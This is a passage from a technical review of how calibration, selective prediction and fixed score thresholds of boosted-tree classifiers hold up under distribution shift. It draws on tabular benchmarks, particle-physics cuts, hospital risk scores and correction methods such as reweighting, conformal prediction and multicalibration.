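| Other climates | 65.9% | 48.3% |
| Later months | 66.3% | 48.6% |
| Both | 65.7% | 51.5% |

Climate and season mattered about equally. But even with both additions, accuracy was still 14 points lower on the shifted half than on the familiar half, compared with 22 points originally. Of that 8-point reduction, 1 point came from a loss of accuracy on the familiar half. Malinin and colleagues label the last row "no shift", but if the additions did not include summer records from snow climates, some of the remaining difference is also due to shift.

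The familiar half may also be too easy. *TabReD* (Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues, 2024) lists the commonly used in-domain split of the weather data among data sets with leakage over time. The familiar test records come from the same months as the training records, so a model may have trained on a report from the same station a few hours earlier. It may also have trained on reports from after the time it is predicting, which a forecasting service never has.

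Accuracy alone can't show whether snow-climate weather is harder to predict or the model has learned relations that don't hold there. The difference matters for abstention. In the first case, a well-calibrated model would give lower probabilities and abstain more. In the second, the model's probabilities can stay high while its errors increase.

### Accuracy losses on other tabular data

In *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) assembled 15 binary classification tasks from credit, health care, education and public policy. For each task, they tuned XGBoost and LightGBM, chose the one with the higher validation accuracy, and compared its accuracy on new examples from inside and outside the training domain. The table shows a selection of the results.

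| Prediction | What differs outside the training domain | Change in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Pupil's next answer is correct | School | −34.5 |
| Home-equity loan is repaid | Estimated risk level | −22.6 |
| Low-income person has public health insurance | Disability status | −14.5 |
| Patient returns to hospital within 30 days | Source of admission | −5.9 |
| Patient has diabetes | Race | −4.5 |
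| Person voted in a presidential election | Region | −2.6 |
| Income is at least 56,000 dollars | Region | −1.3 |

The median loss over all 15 tasks was 5.1 points. Gardner and colleagues included only tasks on which tuned models had a statistically significant gap, so this figure does not estimate the loss in a typical application. They compared 19 methods in total, and none consistently beat the baselines, which included the boosted trees. Some methods designed for robustness narrowed the gap, but they also lost accuracy inside the training domain.

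Models that were more accurate inside the training domain also tended to be more accurate outside it. Accuracy inside the domain and the change in how common each label was together explained 99% of the variance in accuracy outside it. This change in label frequencies, called label shift, directly affects confidence. Suppose 20% of a bank's applicants defaulted in the training data and 50% default now, but the records within each group look the same as before. The odds of default are then four times as high for every record. An applicant whose old probability of default was 10% now has a probability of 31%, and one at 90% now has 97%. A classifier that still uses the old probabilities predicts repayment for the first applicant and default for the second, both with 90% confidence, so a threshold of 90% accepts both predictions. The repayment prediction is now wrong 31% of the time and the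 default prediction 3% of the time.

*TableShift* and another benchmark, WhyShift, emphasise different kinds of shift. For WhyShift, presented in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) examined natural shifts in five tabular data sets with 86,000 model configurations. They found that changes in the relation between inputs and label were the most prevalent. In the bank example, the new default rate changes the probability of default for every record, so it also changes that relation. Both findings can therefore be true. Gardner and colleagues expect almost all real shifts to be an unknown mixture of kinds.

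The finding on concept shift is the more troubling one for abstention, because such a shift leaves every record's score unchanged. According to the summary of the WhyShift results in *Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (Helli, Schnurr and colleagues, 2024), boosted trees did better than other methods, but the gap between familiar and new data remained.

TabReD studies slower change. Rubachev and colleagues collected eight data sets from industry, including loan defaults, insurance sales and delivery times, and tested each model on a later period than the one it trained on. Boosted trees and simple neural networks with a special encoding of the numerical columns did best on average. XGBoost's lead was smaller with time-based splits than with random ones, so random splits had overstated it. They also reviewed 100 data sets from existing benchmarks. Of those without other problems, 53 could contain drift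 over time, but only 15 had the timestamps needed to test for it. Many experiments that are supposedly free of shift may therefore use random splits of drifting data, which conceal the drift.

The main findings of all three benchmarks are about predictive performance. They support continuing to use boosted trees on shifted data, but they don't justify trusting a threshold on the score.

### Calibration in later periods

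Helli and colleagues measured the calibration of boosted trees (CatBoost, XGBoost and LightGBM) under shift and compared it with that of their own method, a neural network pretrained on artificial data sets that change over time. They tested on ten real and eight artificial data sets, each split at a point in time. They used the expected calibration error, which groups predictions by stated probability and averages the difference between that probability and the share of correct predictions in each group.

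The table gives the average calibration error of models trained on all earlier periods without a column for the date.

| Model | Real data, training period / later | Artificial data, training period / later |
|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 0.125 / 0.172 | 0.063 / 0.325 |
| XGBoost | 0.138 / 0.153 | 0.097 / 0.245 |
| LightGBM | 0.120 / 0.140 | 0.069 / 0.273 |

On the artificial data, where the shifts were stronger on average, calibration became much worse. A calibration error of 0.325 would result, for example, if predictions made with 90% confidence were right 57.5% of the time. On the real data, the increases were small compared with the uncertainty of the estimates, and the models were already poorly calibrated in the training period. The real data sets were small, partly because the pretrained network could not handle large ones, so the results may not hold for a booster trained on millions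 of records. Helli and colleagues describe the baselines as often overconfident on later data.

When CatBoost was trained on only the most recent period, its calibration error on later real data rose to 0.221 and its AUC for separating the labels fell from 0.79 to 0.75. The examples' recency apparently did not make up for their smaller number. The method built for drift had a calibration error of 0.062, so much of the boosted models' error on these data sets was avoidable.

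These results concern the average difference between predicted probability and accuracy, not how well the probabilities rank the predictions. If the model became overconfident but ranked its predictions in the same order, it would still answer the same cases at a given coverage, but a fixed threshold of 90% would no longer keep selective risk below 10%.

### Why boosting may cope with hidden confounding

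A hidden confounder is an unrecorded cause of both the inputs and the label. For a bank predicting loan defaults, it could be the local economy, which affects applicants' incomes and debts as well as their chance of defaulting at a given income and debt. *When Shift Happens* (2025) reports that label shift, covariate shift and concept shift occur together in real data sets and interprets this as a sign of hidden confounding.

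In *Boosting for Predictive Sufficiency*, Abbavaram, Verma and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation of why boosting does relatively well on such data. They define an environment as a setting, such as a region or a period, in which the confounder has a particular distribution. A prediction is sufficient if the environment adds no information about the outcome once the prediction is known. Suppose a bank's model gives each applicant in a group a 10% probability of default. Region adds no information if the group's default rate is 10% in both the north and the south, but it does if the rates are 5% and 15%. The paper's α limits how much information the environment may add.

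The theorem assumes that each weak learner adds at least a fixed amount of information about the label beyond what the earlier ones supplied. Abbavaram and colleagues show that boosting then needs only finitely many rounds to produce a prediction that is sufficient up to α. That number of rounds is the information missing at the start divided by the minimum gain per round. If 0.3 bits are missing and each round adds 0.003, 100 rounds are enough. The prediction is then within α of the best possible from the inputs and the environment together, so knowing the environment too would improve it by at most α.

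The assumption is strong, because trees can't supply information the inputs lack. If two regions have very different default rates for applicants with identical records, and nothing in the records indicates the region, the gains must stop before reaching the theorem's target. The result therefore applies when confounding leaves traces in the recorded columns that a flexible model can use to infer the environment, but not to every concept shift.

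Sufficiency is still closer than accuracy to what abstention requires. If it held exactly, a score would imply the same chance of default in every environment, and a bank could use the same threshold in different regions. But α is an average, and rare environments barely affect it. An environment that makes up 1% of the data can contribute at most 0.08 bits, even if every confident prediction there is wrong. A small α in the training environments also doesn't guarantee anything about an environment unlike all of them.

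Abbavaram and colleagues tested predictive performance and the environments that boosting appears to find. According to their published code, they used artificial data, California house prices and newsgroup posts, and compared the models' clusters with the hidden confounder and with squared error. The work supports the claim that boosted trees can remain accurate under some confounded shifts, but none of the listed experiments tests calibration or abstention, so its implication for confidence is untested.

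### When a higher threshold harms a group

Work on neural networks shows why confidence needs to be tested separately within each group. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues studied this in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2021). *Fair Selective Classification via Sufficiency* summarises their finding that differences between groups can grow as coverage falls, even while overall performance improves. Their experiments did not involve boosting, but the argument about margins holds for any binary classifier with a confidence threshold.

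Raising the threshold slightly improves selective accuracy only if it removes a larger proportion of the wrong answers than of the right ones. When a group's margins follow a bell curve, this is true at every threshold if the curve is centred above zero, and the opposite is true if it is centred below zero. Abstention therefore helps such a group if the classifier gets it right more than half of the time and harms it if the classifier gets it right less than half of the time.

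Suppose the margins of groups A and B are normally distributed, with means of 0.2 for A and −0.04 for B and a standard deviation of 0.2 in each. Group A makes up 90% of inputs.

| Threshold | Group A, coverage / accuracy | Group B, coverage / accuracy | Everyone, coverage / accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% / 84% | 100% / 42% | 100% / 80% |
| 0.2 | 52% / 96% | 33% / 35% | 50% / 92% |
| 0.4 | 16% / 99% | 5% / 28% | 15% / 97% |

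For group B, a higher threshold removed right answers faster than wrong ones, but an operator who saw only the last column would conclude that it made the system safer.

Abstaining on low-confidence examples can lower accuracy even in a group where the classifier is more than 50% accurate, depending on how the margins are distributed. For example, if a classifier is right on 80% of a group with margins of 0.2 and wrong on the other 20% with margins of −0.5, abstaining when the absolute margin is below 0.3 leaves only errors. Small margins on correct predictions are plausible in boosted trees, since AdaBoost and LightGBM can both lower the normalised score of an easy example as training continues. Finding out whether natural shifts often produce large negative margins as well requires labelled margins from each group.

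Rabanser and Papernot measured the gap between the actual and ideal risk-coverage curves separately at each level of shift, and so could show that it widened as shift increased for their neural networks. The weather scores cannot be used to make this comparison for boosted trees, because the shifted records have no separate curve. The comparison needs the ideal curve because lower accuracy raises selective risk even when the ranking is perfect.

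In *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, Liang, Peng and Sun (2024) proposed margin-based confidence scores for neural networks. Their margin is a gap between the network's outputs, such as the difference between the largest and the second largest, so it can be computed without the true label. In a gradient-boosted classifier with two labels, the corresponding gap is the absolute value of the log-odds and ranks inputs as |F(x)| does. With more labels, the gap can rank inputs differently from the highest probability. Outputs of 4, 2 and −5 give a highest probability of 88%, while outputs of 4, 2 and 2 give 79%, but the gap is 2 in both cases. The weather experiments did not include this score.

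### The measurement that is missing

The available ranking figures for boosted classifiers under natural shift come from mixtures of familiar and shifted records. The calibration figures are averages over all levels of confidence, which can look acceptable even when the most confident predictions are unreliable. The published weather tables do not report coverage at a fixed threshold, but the AUC of 66% between shifted and familiar records allows a rough estimate. If uncertainty were normally distributed with equal variance in both halves, a threshold at which the CatBoost ensemble answered 80% of familiar records would have it answer about 60% of shifted ones. The ensemble would therefore abstain more often under shift, but this estimate does not show how many of its remaining answers would be wrong.

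A direct test would be to choose a threshold on familiar records, keep it fixed, and report coverage and selective risk separately for each climate and season. Comparing each group's risk-coverage curve with the ideal curve for the same accuracy would show whether higher risk comes from poor ranking or harder data. Malinin and colleagues released the weather data and their baseline code, and the records include the labels, dates and climate types needed for this test.

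## Boosted scores in use: particle physics and medicine

Particle physicists and hospitals already use boosted scores with fixed thresholds, and researchers have measured how well some of those thresholds work on new data. But few of these systems abstain. Physicists discard every event below a cut, and most hospital scores only trigger alerts.

### Keeping events above a cut

A particle detector records far more background events than signal events, the kind physicists are looking for. Physicists usually can't label real events one by one, so they train classifiers on simulated events, whose type they know. Applying such a classifier to detector data therefore always involves some distribution shift.

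The MiniBooNE experiment at Fermilab, an American laboratory, looked for muon neutrinos that turn into electron neutrinos. In *Boosted Decision Trees as an Alternative to Artificial Neural Networks*, Roe, Yang and colleagues (2005) used AdaBoost to train 1,000 trees, each with 45 leaves, on 20,000 simulated signal events and 30,000 background events. Each event had 52 measurements. On simulated test events, with cuts that kept about half of the signal, the best neural network let through about 1.5 times as much of one major type of background as boosting did.

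Unlike the threshold in selective prediction, this cut applies to the signed score, so it removes events that the classifier confidently classifies as background along with the uncertain ones. Physicists can also tolerate some background among the accepted events. They count these events, subtract the expected background and divide by the signal efficiency, the share of signal events that pass the cut. Suppose 500 events pass and the expected background is 400. With an efficiency of 20%, the remaining 100 events imply 500 signal events in total. If the efficiency in real data is only 16%, the true number is 625. An error in the efficiency biases the result even if the score ranks events perfectly.

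Roe and colleagues say that getting simulation to agree with data is a challenge, both for the 52 measurements and for the boosted score. They simulated events with 18 different parameter settings and got consistent results. The score distributions of real and simulated events also had similar shapes. These checks are reassuring but incomplete, because all 18 settings could share a flaw, and two mixtures of signal and background can have similar score distributions even if different events pass the cut.

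### Testing the cut on known events

A more direct test uses a control sample of real events whose type physicists can establish without the classifier. If the cut accepts the same share of these events as of their simulated counterparts, the efficiency estimated from simulation is probably right for similar events.

Adachi, Adamczyk and colleagues (2023) needed such a test for *Evidence for B⁺ → K⁺νν̄ decays*, which reports a search at the Belle II experiment in Japan for B mesons that decay into a kaon and two neutrinos. The neutrinos escape undetected, so there were no clearly identified real examples. The researchers instead used B mesons that decay into a kaon and a J/ψ particle, which then decays into two muons. The muons make these events easy to recognise, and the sample of 7,214 had only about 2% background.

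The physicists took recorded J/ψ events, deleted the muons to mimic neutrinos, which escape undetected, and replaced the kaon with one from a simulated signal decay. They made the same changes to simulated J/ψ events and ran both sets through the two boosted classifiers from their main analysis. The ratio of the efficiency in data to that in simulation was 1.00 ± 0.03.

A second analysis of the same experiment gave a different result. It first reconstructed the other B meson from each collision, using gradient-boosted trees to estimate the probability that a reconstruction was correct. Real control events passed this step only 0.68 ± 0.06 times as often as simulated ones. Without a correction, the analysis would have underestimated the number of signal decays by about a third.

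Two searches from 2026 needed similar corrections. *Search for the decay B⁺ → K⁺τ⁺τ⁻* (2026) used factors of 0.76 for Belle, the predecessor of Belle II, and 0.74 for Belle II. *Search for the B⁰ → K⁰_S τ⁺τ⁻ decay* (2026) used average factors of 0.753 and 0.767, and attributes the discrepancy to the B meson decay rates and models in the simulation. A later boosted cut in the same search was equally efficient in data and simulation, within a statistical uncertainty of about 10%.

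A simulation can predict the signal efficiency correctly and still get the background wrong. Belle II also collects data at a slightly lower energy, where collisions can't produce pairs of B mesons and every event is background. Adachi and colleagues found 40% more of these events in the main analysis's signal region than the simulation predicted, even after adjusting the simulation to resemble the data. By contrast, the simulation's predicted efficiency for signal-like events was accurate to within about 3% with the same classifiers and cuts.

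A high score also does not make an event likely to be signal. In the highest-scoring part of that region, the researchers expected 40 signal events and 977 background events, so about 96% would be background. The first classifier had trained on signal and background with equal total weight, whereas real signal is extremely rare. This is an extreme label shift, and physicists can work with it because they estimate the background separately.

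Control samples also have to resemble the signal in the classifier's inputs. *Observation of the decay B⁰ → J/ψω at Belle II* (2024) used a control sample from a different decay that also produces an ω particle, because the classifier's inputs depended only on the ω's decay products. If the control sample resembles the signal less closely, an efficiency measured on it may not apply to the signal.

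### Corrections that change from year to year

The CMS experiment at the Large Hadron Collider shows how a fixed score cut can behave as a detector changes. The CMS Collaboration (2022), in *Measurement of the B⁰_s → μ⁺μ⁻ decay properties*, trained XGBoost to find a rare decay into two muons. It used simulated events as signal and real events with a muon-pair mass outside the expected signal range as background. The analysis kept events with a score above 0.9 and put those above 0.99 in a purer category.

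The control sample again consisted of decays into a kaon and a J/ψ. To match it to the signal, the physicists selected low-momentum kaons and rescaled one input by a factor of about 1.6. The table gives the efficiency in data divided by the efficiency in simulation.

| Year of data | Score above 0.9 | Score above 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1.011 ± 0.013 | 1.058 ± 0.019 |
| 2017 | 0.939 ± 0.007 | 0.891 ± 0.008 |
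| 2018 | 0.903 ± 0.008 | 0.885 ± 0.010 |

The discrepancy was larger at the stricter cut in all three years. Raising a threshold in response to a shift can therefore make coverage harder to predict, but these ratios don't measure the error rate among accepted events.

The cause remains unclear. CMS installed a new inner detector before the 2017 run, and power-converter failures that year left about 11% of it unresponsive. Engineers fixed most of the problems before 2018, yet the discrepancy grew. The CMS Collaboration could not find a single variable that would compensate for it. They made a second estimate by reweighting the simulation to match the control data, which gave corrections of 0.991, 0.949 and 0.917 at the lower cut. They used these values and added an uncertainty of 2% to 3% for the difference between the methods.

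### Making the efficiency uniform

A single correction factor can also fail when the efficiency varies between kinds of signal event. Suppose a cut keeps 80% of signal events in one region and 40% in another. If 80% of simulated signal events are in the first region, the overall efficiency is 72%. If real events are split evenly between the regions, it is 60%, even though the simulation gives the correct efficiency for each region. A cut that keeps 70% of signal events in both regions would have an overall efficiency of 70% for any mixture.

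Stevens and Williams (2013), in *uBoost*, changed AdaBoost to produce such a cut. Ordinary boosting favours some regions because background is more common in others, or because the inputs separate signal from background better in some places. uBoost multiplies AdaBoost's weight for each signal event by a factor that depends on the local efficiency, which it estimates from the 100 nearest signal events. The factor is

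e^(β(target efficiency − local efficiency)),

where β = ln((1 − e′)/e′) and e′ is the weighted average size of the difference between target and local efficiency. If e′ is 0.1 and the target is 70%, a signal event in a region with 40% efficiency has its weight multiplied by about 1.9, and one in a region with 80% efficiency by about 0.8. Background events keep their usual AdaBoost weights.

The local efficiencies depend on where the cut is placed, so uBoost trains a separate boosted classifier for each of about 100 target efficiencies. An event's final score is the fraction of these classifiers whose cut it passes.

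In simulations of an invented particle decay, an AdaBoost cut that kept 70% of the signal overall kept much less in some regions than in others. uBoost kept the signal much more evenly across regions, but it separated signal from background slightly less well overall in both tests, though the difference was very small in one. It took about 125 times as long to train as AdaBoost and processed about 250 events per second, compared with nearly 20,000 for AdaBoost. *New approaches for boosting to uniformity* (Rogozhnikov, Bukva and colleagues, 2014) developed further methods of this kind, partly to stop cuts from creating false signal peaks in the distribution of particle masses.

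Uniform efficiency protects against a change in the mixture of signal events, which is a form of covariate shift, but not against a fault in the simulation of one region, because uBoost measures local efficiency on simulated events. uBoost also evens out signal coverage rather than the error rate, so background can still be concentrated in particular regions.

### Alerts on hospital wards

Hospitals can compare a score with each patient's later outcome. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of a gradient-boosted score that estimates the risk that a ward patient will die or move to intensive care within 24 hours. The score uses 97 features, including vital signs, laboratory results and nursing records. The team trained it on 901,491 admissions to seven hospitals in Illinois and tested it at 21 hospitals in other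 states. The results supported its clearance by the US Food and Drug Administration.

The score had an AUC of 0.834 on 1,769,461 past admissions from 2009 to 2023, and 0.828 on 205,946 new admissions in 2023 and 2024, when it was calculated in real time. The AUC fell partly because the mix of hospitals changed. The health system with the lowest AUC supplied 53% of past admissions but 80% of new ones. Within that system, the AUC rose from 0.807 to 0.817.

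Churpek and colleagues report calibration only for the new admissions, so we cannot tell whether it had changed from the past admissions. The intercept was 0.36 and the slope was 1.07. If these describe a line relating predicted to observed log-odds, a predicted risk of 1% corresponds to an observed risk of about 1%, and a predicted risk of 30% to about 37%. This fits their finding that the model underestimated risk at high scores.

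Each new observation receives a score from 0 to 100, with no option to abstain. The study evaluated a moderate-risk threshold of 93 and a high-risk threshold of 97. In the past admissions, only 14.2% of scores at or above 97 preceded deterioration within 24 hours, and 38.6% of the observations that preceded deterioration scored at or above 97. Most alerts at this threshold would therefore be false alarms, but they can still be useful because missing a deteriorating patient is much worse than making an unnecessary check. An abstention rule would refer uncertain cases for review, whereas here a score just below the alert threshold is treated the same as a score of 5.

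### A heart attack score with a middle zone

CoDE-ACS, a set of XGBoost models for diagnosing heart attacks, comes closer to abstention. It combines the blood level of troponin, a protein released by damaged heart muscle, with age, symptoms and other information to give a score from 0 to 100. In *Machine learning for diagnosis of myocardial infarction using cardiac troponin concentrations*, Doudesis, Lee and colleagues (2023) classify scores below 3 as low probability and scores of 61 or more as high. Patients with scores in between have a second troponin test.

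The researchers trained the models on 10,038 patients in Scotland and tested them on 10,286 patients from seven studies in six countries, where the AUC was 0.953. The table gives approximate coverage and selective risk, which are calculated from the published results by treating the low and high zones as answers and the middle zone as abstention.

| Method | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
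| Fixed troponin thresholds, first test | 43% | 14% |
| CoDE-ACS, first test | 71% | 4% |
| CoDE-ACS, after a second test where needed | 87% | 5% |

CoDE-ACS answered more cases than the fixed thresholds and made fewer errors in the cases it answered. About nine in ten of its errors at the first test were high scores for patients who had not had the type of heart attack in question. A high score was correct for 78.5% of the men who received one, but only 67.5% of the women.

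The share of high-zone scores that were right fell from 75.5% in the main test group, where 13% of patients had a heart attack, to 61.5% in a US group of 1,571 patients, where only 4% did. The lower rate of heart attacks does not fully account for this change. If only that rate had changed (pure label shift), the same shares of patients with and without a heart attack would have reached the high zone, and only about 47% of high scores would have been right. Instead, both shares were lower in the US group, at about 38% rather than 61% for patients with a heart attack and 1.0% rather than 2.9% for the others. However, only 39 patients were in the high zone, so the true accuracy there could plausibly be from 45% to 77%. The published interval of 59.1% to 63.9% seems much too narrow.

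The researchers applied the score to existing study data, so these results do not show what happens when doctors act on it. The review *Acute coronary syndromes* notes that a standard European pathway was nominally better at ruling out heart attacks and calls for thorough evaluation on independent data. CoDE-ACS is the only system described here with a zone that works like abstention, and the evidence for it does not come from routine use.

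### Several changes at once

Field data show the combined effect of real changes but seldom identify the cause. *Machine learning-based prediction of prolonged length of stay in older patients* tested an XGBoost model on patients with diabetes and heart disease. Its calibration slope was 1.013 and its intercept −0.039 in the internal validation set, compared with 0.889 and −0.484 in an external set. Interpreted as before, these figures mean that a stated probability of 90% for a long stay corresponded to about 90% internally but only 81% externally. The Brier score nevertheless improved from 0.161 to 0.147, but it also depends on how common the outcome is, so an improvement can hide worse calibration.

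The external hospital may have had healthier patients, different discharge practices or different ways of recording the inputs, and the calibration figures can't distinguish between these. *Targeted cystatin C testing for large negative eGFR discordance in adults* also found calibration drift between centres in an XGBoost model for kidney testing, and recalibrated the model with local outcomes.

One comparison in the eCARTv5 study isolates a change in measurement. For 162,335 of the new admissions, Churpek and colleagues later recalculated the scores from the stored records. The patients and the model were the same, but the AUC was 0.825 with the stored records and 0.817 in real time. This difference of 0.008 is slightly larger than the fall in AUC between the past and new admissions. Staff sometimes correct values or backdate vital signs, so stored records can contain information that was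 unavailable in real time.

Clinical response is harder to separate. Suppose a hospital receives alerts for 1,000 patients, 142 of whom would deteriorate without extra care. If the alerts lead to treatment that prevents a third of these cases, the share of correct alerts falls from 14.2% to about 9.5%, even though the score is as good as before and patients are better off. Responding to alerts can also raise this share, because eCARTv5 counts a transfer to intensive care as deterioration. If an alert leads staff to transfer a patient who would have recovered on the ward, the alert counts as correct.

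## Corrections that use unlabelled data, groups or a second signal

A bank may wait years to learn which borrowers repay, but it sees new applications every day. Some corrections use these unlabelled inputs to estimate how much the model's error rate has risen. Others prepare the model for a change in the mix of groups, or add a second signal to the score. No method that uses only inputs can detect pure concept shift, so each correction assumes that something about the labels has stayed the same.

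### Reweighting held-out errors

Under covariate shift, old labelled examples are still valid evidence, but they appear in the wrong proportions. Importance weighting corrects this by weighting each held-out example in proportion to its density ratio.

Suppose a bank has 10,000 held-out applicants, of whom 9,000 are employees and 1,000 are self-employed. It then starts taking applications online, and half of the new applicants are self-employed. The density ratio is 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 for employees and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for the self-employed. The table gives invented results at two thresholds.

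| Threshold | Answered, employees / self-employed | Wrong, employees / self-employed | Selective risk, old mix | Selective risk, new mix | Coverage, new mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5,400 / 600 | 54 / 66 | 2.0% | 6.0% | 60% |
| 0.7 | 4,500 / 300 | 18 / 12 | 0.6% | 1.8% | 40% |

At a threshold of 0.5, the weighted number of errors is 54 × 0.56 + 66 × 5 = 360 out of 6,000 weighted answers. The selective risk has tripled to 6%, although coverage is 60% under both mixes. To get back below 2%, the bank has to raise the threshold to 0.7 and answer only 40% of applicants.

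Unequal weights make the estimate noisier. The 66 errors among the self-employed account for 330 of the 360 weighted errors, and the 6,000 answered examples carry about as much information as 2,160 equally weighted ones.

The bank usually does not know which groups have changed, but it can train a second classifier to tell held-out inputs from new ones. If this classifier is trained on equal numbers of each and gives an input a probability p of being new, the estimated density ratio is p/(1 − p). For a self-employed applicant, p should be 5/6, which gives a ratio of 5. When p is close to 1, small errors change the ratio a lot, since 0.99 gives 99 and 0.995 gives 199. A boosted classifier can easily make errors of this size, because its probabilities often become too extreme as training continues.

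### Tests of estimated weights on XGBoost

*Entropic Projection Alignment* (Amoukou, Albini and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of choosing the weights for XGBoost models. Its own method, EPA, avoids estimating the density ratio. EPA sorts the values in each column into ten bins and weights the held-out examples so that each bin has the same share of them as of the new inputs. It does the same for the model's predictions. Many sets of weights meet these conditions, and EPA takes the one closest to equal weights. In the bank example, matching the column for employment type gives exactly the weights 0.56 and 5.

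The researchers created 292 covariate shifts by splitting three data sets on one column at a time. In a second series, they also changed the share of positive labels, from 20% in the old data to 50% in the new. A third series used census records from different American states and years. The table gives the average gap between the estimated and the actual error, in percentage points. Error is the difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, averaged over all inputs. SEES, from *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022), is an earlier method for simultaneous changes in the labels and a few columns.

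| What changed | Actual rise in error | Domain classifier | SEES | EPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One column | 0 to 11 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| One column | 11 to 21 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| One column and the labels | 21 to 27 | 20.3 | 12.7 | 3.4 |
| One column and the labels | 27 to 34 | 24.9 | 22.2 | 6.4 |
| State and year | 24 to 34 | 16.7 | 18.6 | 5.5 |

When only one column changed, the domain classifier (the second classifier described above) estimated the error to within three points. When the labels changed too, its estimates were off by nearly as much as the error had risen. On the census data, they were off by more than half of the rise. Reweighting by estimated density ratios was therefore accurate when its assumption held, but otherwise it made the boosted classifier look more reliable than it was.

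EPA did much better on the harder shifts, but it's not clear why. Its weights depend only on the inputs and the predictions, so they can't change how often applicants with a given record default. EPA can also miss changes in how columns combine. If young high earners become more common while the overall shares of young applicants and high earners stay the same, every column already matches, and the change could show up only in the bins for the predictions.

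The test was also easier than many real shifts because the old data always included a tenth of the examples from the other side of each split, so the models had already seen some of the new population. A bank entering a new country may have no examples from the new population. Amoukou and colleagues estimated the error over all inputs and did not reset an abstention threshold.

### Weighted conformal prediction

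Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a set of labels that contains the true one at a chosen rate, say 90%. It calculates a strangeness score for each held-out example, such as one minus the model's probability for the true label, and finds the value that 90% of these scores stay below. If that value is 0.7, the set for a new input contains every label with a probability of at least 0.3. An applicant with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 gets one label, and the system answers. An applicant with 0.6 and 0.4 gets both, and the system abstains.

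The guarantee requires new inputs to come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?* (Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön, 2023) tested the ordinary version on neural networks that predict a number from an image. The intervals contained the true value at about the right rate when there was no shift, but were far too narrow on many of the shifted data sets.

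Tibshirani and colleagues proposed a weighted version for covariate shift in 2019. It weights each held-out strangeness score by its density ratio before finding the 90% point, and adds an infinite score weighted by the new input's own density ratio. In the bank example the held-out weights add up to 10,000, so a self-employed applicant with a ratio of 5 makes almost no difference. But an applicant with a ratio of 2,000 would hold 2,000/12,000, or 17%, of the total weight. Since that is more than 10%, no finite cut-off reaches the 90% point, so the set contains both labels and the system abstains. The method therefore automatically abstains on inputs that are too rare in the old data, if the estimated ratios are accurate.

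The guarantee covers all inputs, not just those the system answers. A set with both labels always contains the true label, so every miss falls on an answered input. If 60% of inputs get a single label, the rest get both, and 10% of all sets miss the true label, the selective risk is 10/60, or 17%. A bank that wants a selective risk of 2% at that coverage needs sets that miss the true label on only 1.2% of all inputs.

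### Calibrating on many groups at once

The bank's threshold failed because answers with the same stated probability were right at different rates in the two groups. Suppose the model gave every answer a probability of 98%, but was right 99% of the time for employees and 89% of the time for the self-employed, which averages 98% in the old mix. If it had instead stated 99% for employees and 89% for the self-employed, its probabilities would have stayed correct in any mix of the two groups, and a threshold of 95% would have rejected the self-employed applicants.

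A model is multicalibrated when its probabilities are accurate within every group in a large collection, at every level of predicted probability. The groups can overlap, so a young self-employed applicant can belong to several. *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2024) gives a general definition in which a function h(x) describes how strongly each input belongs to a group. For every h in the collection, h(x) times the difference between the outcome and the predicted probability v is averaged separately at each v. For each h, the absolute values of these averages, weighted by how often each v occurs, must add up to at most a tolerance α.

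This definition gives a guarantee under covariate shift. One finds the calibration error in the new distribution by multiplying each old example's deviation by its density ratio. If the density ratio is one of the functions h, the definition already limits that error to α. The guarantee therefore holds, without any new inputs, for every shift whose density ratio is in the collection. Kim and colleagues (2022) called this property universal adaptability.

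Small groups need especially accurate calibration. If the collection contains only the two employment groups and α is 0.5 percentage points, the density ratio is 0.56 times one group's indicator plus 5 times the other's. The calibration error in the new mix can reach (0.56 + 5) × 0.5, or about 2.8 percentage points.

Standard multicalibration algorithms need a list of groups. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a method used at Meta that finds the groups with LightGBM. It adds the model's current prediction to the data as a column and fits a small gradient-boosted model to the remaining errors. A tree can then isolate, for example, self-employed applicants with predicted probabilities above 95% and lower their scores. The correction may create new errors elsewhere, so MCGrad repeats the process with the updated predictions. It stops when the loss on held-out data no longer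 falls, which took 20 to 35 rounds on four of the larger data sets.

On 11 public data sets, with logistic regression as the starting model, MCGrad reduced the largest calibration error across a wide range of groups by 56% on average. On groups fixed in advance, it reduced the error by 54%, compared with 51% for the best method that had been given those groups. Meta also tested it on 27 boosted-tree models in live use that already had Platt scaling, and it did significantly better than Platt scaling alone on 24 of them.

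Unlike Platt scaling, MCGrad can reorder predictions, because two applicants with the same score can receive different corrections. But the change was usually small. Across 120 models on another Meta platform, MCGrad lowered the median model's calibration error by 54% but raised its AUC by only 0.17%. Abstention depends on the ranking by confidence, which the study did not measure.

None of these tests deliberately changed the distribution. The closest evidence comes from the models that got worse. In a later round with 65 models, calibration error rose by at least 26% for one in ten. Tax and colleagues inspected some of the poor results and traced most to mistakes in setting up the data, including training and test sets that clearly came from different populations. Universal adaptability guarantees protection only if the columns can describe the shift and the training data contain enough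 examples from the groups that become more common. If the bank doesn't record employment type, and nothing else in the record reveals it, MCGrad can't separate the two groups.

### Estimating errors without labels

An operator who can't improve the probabilities may still want to know whether to keep using them. The simplest estimate of the model's accuracy on new inputs is its average confidence on them, expressed as a probability. This estimate is correct if the model is calibrated on those inputs, but under distribution shift the model often isn't.

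Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC) in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022). If a model has an error rate of 10% on held-out data, ATC finds the confidence threshold that 10% of the held-out inputs fall below. If 18% of new inputs fall below the same threshold, ATC estimates an error rate of 18% on them. In their experiments with neural networks for images and text, the estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

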